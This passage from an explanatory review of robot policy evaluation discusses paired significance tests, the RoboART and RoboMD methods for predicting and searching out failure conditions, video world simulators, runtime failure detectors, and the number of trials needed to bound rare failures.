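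Because the robot walked the same 15 routes each time, the results can be compared route by route. Only routes with different outcomes count, as *Does a Learned Corrector Beat a Simple Retreat?* (2026) explains. If a disturbance has no effect, each of those routes is equally likely to change for the better or for the worse, like a coin toss. The probability that all $k$ of them change in the same direction is

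$$p = 2\times\left(\tfrac12\right)^k$$

This is the simplest case of McNemar's test. Researchers conventionally call a result significant if $p$ is below 0.05, which here requires at least six changed routes.

HumiAct failed on only one route with clean images, so its successes could have fallen from 14 to seven in only two ways. Either it lost seven routes and gained none ($p=0.016$), or it lost eight and gained one ($p=0.039$). Both support a real loss. The evidence that HumiAct does worse with grey images than a blind replayed walk is suggestive but not conclusive. Even the strongest possible case, in which HumiAct failed on five routes that the replay completed and completed none that the replay failed, gives $p=0.063$.

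The paper's own paired tests are also mixed. With grey images, GR00T completed every route that HumiAct did, plus four more ($p=0.125$). *Beyond Decoupled Control* nevertheless calls HumiAct's larger drop significant, for two reasons. The first is an interval calculated by repeatedly resampling the 15 routes. But HumiAct never did better than GR00T on any route, so it couldn't come out ahead in any resample, and the interval excludes zero too easily. The second is a test of path efficiency with $p=0.041$, which is one of many comparisons in the same table. The evidence on stalling is somewhat better. Under heavy blur, GR00T stalled on six routes and HumiAct on none ($p=0.031$).

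Detecting smaller differences takes far more trials. Distinguishing a success rate of 60 per cent from one of 70 per cent takes about 356 independent trials per policy, according to *Physical AI*. Testing both policies from the same starts can reduce this number. By the standard formula for paired outcomes, about 155 shared starts are enough if one policy succeeds and the other fails on 20 per cent of them. If the start made no difference to the outcome, that share would be 46 per cent, and pairing would not reduce the number of trials.

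Common practice falls well short of these numbers. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026) describes a protocol from the Toyota Research Institute with 50 physical runs and 200 simulated ones for each task, policy and condition. The survey adds that a test of unfamiliar objects should count objects rather than runs, because a hundred attempts at one new cup give little evidence about other cups. It also points to a method that needs fewer runs, in which testers give each run a graded score and stop as soon as the evidence is strong enough.

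Paired simulations can fail to give two policies the same starting states. Islam (2026), in *Verifying Test-State Identity in Paired Evaluation of Vision-Language-Action Models*, examined a simulator that runs several copies of a scene in parallel. When some copies finished early, the next four runs began from starts 20, 5, 22 and 7 instead of 4, 5, 6 and 7. Two policies that finish at different times can therefore receive different starts under the same run number. In an artificial example, wrong pairing can change $p$ from 0.109 to 0.00003. The experiment used simple stand-ins for the policies, so it shows that the error can happen, but not how often it has affected published results.

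### RoboART

RoboART predicts how a policy will cope with a new condition without running the robot in it. Majumdar, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Red Teaming*, developed it at Google DeepMind. ("Red teaming" means deliberately looking for ways to make a system fail.) It works in four steps:

1. An image generator edits about 100 photographs from the start of normal runs, following an instruction such as "add a person close to the table". It makes four versions of each photograph. A vision-language model picks the best version, or rejects them all if none matches the instruction.
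2. The policy's own network converts each edited photograph into a list of numbers, $\phi(o)$. RoboART compares this list with those for normal training photographs and measures the distance to the nearest few.
3. RoboART sets a threshold distance using normal photographs. If the policy normally succeeds in 65 per cent of runs, the threshold is chosen so that about 65 per cent of normal photographs fall below it.
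4. The share of edited photographs below the threshold is the predicted success rate.

For two photographs $o$ and $o'$, the distance is

$$d(o,o')=1-\frac{\phi(o)\cdot\phi(o')}{\|\phi(o)\|\,\|\phi(o')\|}$$

It is zero when the two lists are proportional and grows as they point in different directions. If 80 of 100 photographs edited to show blue light exceed the threshold, the predicted success rate is 20 per cent.

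Majumdar and colleagues tested RoboART's predictions with more than 500 physical trials of two policies that grasped objects. They varied 12 conditions, including coloured light, coloured tables, added objects, a person nearby and a different table height. Both policies normally succeeded in about 65 per cent of runs. RoboART correctly predicted that changing the table height could reduce success much more than having a person nearby. Raising or lowering the table by a few centimetres could cut success to about 10 per cent, while a person standing nearby made little difference.

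The predicted success rate was wrong by an average of 10 percentage points for a policy that combined learned movements with a motion planner, and by 19 for a policy that used learned movements only. The rank correlations between predicted and real difficulty were 0.8 and 0.7 respectively, where 1 would be a perfect ranking.

Some of this error comes from the small number of physical trials. With about 20 per condition, even a perfect prediction could appear to be wrong by up to nine points on average, so an error of 10 points is very good, but 19 is not. If the true success rates were spread evenly between 10 and 65 per cent, someone who always guessed the midpoint would be wrong by only about 14 points. That person would have to know the range in advance, however, and could not rank the conditions. The rankings are therefore better evidence for RoboART than the average errors are.

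RoboART also depends on settings an engineer must choose in advance, such as how many neighbouring photographs to use. With the worst settings Majumdar and colleagues tried, the rank correlation fell to 0.49 for one policy and 0.17 for the other.

The method has several limitations. Its lighting edits leave shadows unchanged, and an added object may appear in inconsistent positions in the overhead and wrist images. It can't account for changes that a photograph doesn't show, such as a heavier object. An unusual image also may not cause the controller to fail. When the researchers used real photographs of the new conditions instead of edited ones, the average errors were 20 and 21 points, though they had only about 20 photographs per condition.

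RoboART checks only the start of a run, so it can't detect delays, frozen images or disturbances that begin later. The 12 conditions also didn't include a moved camera. The closest was a change in the table's height, which moves the objects relative to the overhead camera. The researchers imitated this change simply by enlarging part of the photograph.

The predictions can guide training. The researchers added about 100 demonstrations in each of the three conditions predicted to be worst, which raised success there two- to sevenfold. Success also improved in other lighting and background conditions. They didn't compare this with adding demonstrations in three randomly chosen conditions, so it is unclear how much the predictions helped.

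### A learned search for weaknesses

RoboART tests a list of conditions that someone has written. Sagar, Duan and colleagues (2024), in *RoboMD*, use reinforcement learning to search for harmful conditions instead. Their method starts with recorded runs under various colours, objects and lighting, each labelled as a success or a failure. A network turns each run's image and a short description into a list of 512 numbers, which acts as a position on a map. Training arranges the map by minimising

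$$\sum_{i,j}\begin{cases} d_{ij} & \text{if runs } i \text{ and } j \text{ had the same outcome}\\ \max(0,\,m-d_{ij}) & \text{if they had different outcomes}\end{cases}$$

where $d_{ij}$ is the distance between two runs. The first line pulls runs with the same outcome together, and the second pushes runs with different outcomes at least a distance $m$ apart. A second policy then moves around the map. It earns reward for finding failures and loses reward for repeating itself or straying far from recorded runs. Each step is cheap because the robot doesn't move. The method takes the outcome at each new position from the nearest recorded run.

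When Sagar and colleagues gave RoboMD pairs of conditions, one that caused failure and one that didn't, it ranked them correctly in 81 per cent of cases on average. GPT-4o, a general-purpose model, scored 54 per cent after seeing five examples, and guessing would give 50. On 21 variations not used to train the search, RoboMD's accuracy ranged from 61 to 80 per cent across four simulated tasks, though with so few variations, 61 per cent could easily be luck.

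A policy retrained on the failures RoboMD ranked highest reached 92.8 per cent accuracy, compared with 85.5 per cent for a policy retrained on all known failures, which took about seven times as much data. This is better evidence than RoboART's that the failures found are useful for training, because it compares the selected failures with a broader set.

In *Geometric Red-Teaming for Robotic Manipulation* (2025), Goel, Wang and colleagues search for object shapes that make a policy fail. Their program bends and stretches an object's shape in a simulator while keeping it structurally valid. Unlike dimming the light, which changes only the image, changing an object's shape may mean the robot needs a different grasp.

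### Testing a policy inside a generated video

A video simulator can show what happens after the first image. The policy chooses a movement from a generated image, and a video model then generates what the cameras would see next. In *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025), Google DeepMind's robotics team adapted its Veo 2 video model to do this for the four cameras of a two-armed robot. To test a new condition, the team edited a photograph of the scene, generated the other three views and ran the policy in the simulator for eight seconds. People then judged the videos.

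The team compared the results with more than 1,600 physical trials of eight policies on five tasks. Under normal conditions, the simulator ranked the policies accurately. For the best policy, it also correctly predicted that extra objects would do the least harm, a coloured cloth on the table more, and an unfamiliar target the most. To measure ranking errors, the team found the largest real difference in success that the simulator put in the wrong order for each condition. These differences averaged only six percentage points.

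Predicted and real success rates had a correlation of 0.86, but this was calculated from only four kinds of change, or five conditions if normal scenes are included. With so few points, unrelated numbers would give a correlation this strong about 6 to 14 per cent of the time. The simulator's success rates were also consistently too low, and a constant error does not affect correlation.

The simulator's videos can show how a policy fails, which RoboART cannot do. When told to pick up an unfamiliar pink brush, the arm went for a banana instead. The simulator also predicted that the robot would touch a person's hand while grabbing a block, and close a laptop on a pair of scissors. The team reproduced both failures with props.

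Contact between the gripper and small objects is still difficult to simulate, and objects sometimes appear in the simulation without a cause. The changes didn't include blur, delays or a moved camera, so the results don't show that the simulator can predict the effects of those faults.

Papers on newer simulators report closer agreement with physical tests. *ProWorld* (2026) predicts the robot's joint positions as well as its camera images, and its success rates correlated with physical results at 0.95 for three policies on four tasks. *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.983 for six policies, each tested in 90 sessions. But the second simulator received each policy's full sequence of actions in advance, so the test showed that it could judge the results of given actions but did not show whether it could predict how a policy would react to disturbed images.

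A common error is to show a missed grasp as a successful one. *DreamTrue* (2026) reduced the average error in success rates from 12.9 to 7.1 points, largely by correcting this. It too received the actions in advance, and it was compared with a conventional simulator rather than a physical robot. Both simulators in *Persistent Robot World Models* (2026) made tasks look easier than they were, the opposite of Veo's error. Engineers could use a few physical trials to correct a constant error in either direction, but they would have to check the direction for each simulator.

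Testers may also have to recheck the simulator for each policy. *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) warns that a simulator adjusted to familiar policies can give wrong results for one that reaches new situations or exploits errors in the video. Disturbances make wrong results more likely because they push policies into unfamiliar situations.

### Alarms while the robot is working

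No test catches every failure, so researchers also build detectors that warn of failure during a run. Many follow *SAFE* (2025), which monitors a VLA's internal features while the robot acts. According to *SAFECAST* (2026), this method trains a small network on runs labelled as successes or failures to estimate, at every moment, the risk that the run will fail. The detector raises an alarm when this risk score $s_t$ exceeds a threshold $\zeta_t$.

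The threshold changes over time, because some moments in a successful run look riskier than others. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026) explains how to set it with a separate group of successful runs, so that

$$\Pr(s_t\ge\zeta_t \text{ at any time}\mid\text{the run succeeds})\le\alpha$$

If $\alpha$ is 0.05, at most 5 per cent of successful runs should cause a false alarm. Lowering $\alpha$ reduces false alarms but makes the detector miss more failures. The limit on false alarms holds only if the new runs resemble those used to set the threshold, and a disturbance can make them differ just when the detector is most needed. The formula also doesn't guarantee that the detector will catch any failures.

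Even a good detector can give mostly false alarms if failures are rare. Suppose a robot fails in 2 per cent of runs, and its detector catches 90 per cent of failures but also flags 5 per cent of successful runs. In 1,000 runs, the detector would raise 18 correct alarms and 49 false ones.

Simple image-based detectors do much worse than this. Sagar and colleagues tested two small networks on images from three simulated tasks. These are the results in per cent:

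| Task | Small network: failures detected | Small network: false alarms | Larger network: failures detected | Larger network: false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square | 39 | 26 | 60 | 66 |
| Can | 7 | 8 | 10 | 16 |
| Lift | 8 | 13 | 47 | 49 |

A detector that raises alarms at random has equal detection and false-alarm rates, and only one of the six results is better than that. RoboART probably does better because it uses the policy's own features and because predicting the success rate for a condition is easier than predicting the outcome of a single run.

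Predicting the type of failure is even harder. The detector in *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* (2026) predicts the type when it first raises an alarm. On a physical robot with five types of failure, it was right in 54 to 57 per cent of cases on familiar tasks, depending on how the researchers labelled the training data. On unfamiliar tasks, it was right in 13 to 22 per cent of cases, about the same as guessing.

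An alarm must also come early enough to be useful. *FailureSpot* (2026) therefore compares the time of each alarm with the moment the failure began. In the Tesla crashes that NHTSA reviewed, a warning just before impact left the driver almost no time to act.

### Can a test find what nobody imagined?

All these tests cover only the changes someone thought of, and even those are too numerous to test in every combination. Seven factors with five settings each, one of them normal, make 29 conditions if testers change one factor at a time, but 78,125 if they combine them freely. At 50 trials per condition, that is 1,450 runs compared with almost four million. The untested combinations matter because LIBERO-Plus found that pairs of changes often do more harm than their separate effects suggest.

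Automated search can examine thousands of combinations that no person would list. It can also find weaknesses that random testing overlooks, as shown by the computed patches that make robot arms miss. But people set the limits of every search. RoboART's users choose the conditions, RoboMD begins with variations that people expected to cause trouble, and geometric red teaming changes only shape. The Veo team used a language model to filter generated scenarios for its safety tests, but the team had already chosen which kinds of hazard and ambiguity to look for.

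These searches probably wouldn't produce a moving room. RoboART couldn't represent one, because a photograph can't show that a wall is about to slide. A video simulator might show the motion, but someone would have to ask for it. The idea of a moving room came from a theory of how people balance, as did the five predictions for robots.

Random trials in the place where the robot will work include disturbances that testers didn't expect, about as often as these really occur. Rare disturbances take many trials to appear. If a robot completes $n$ independent runs without failing, the 95 per cent upper limit on its failure rate is roughly $3/n$. Fifty successful runs are therefore still compatible with a failure rate of about 6 per cent, and lowering the limit to one in a thousand takes about 3,000 runs without a failure. The result applies only while conditions stay the same, so testers should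 repeat some of the original runs whenever the workplace changes.
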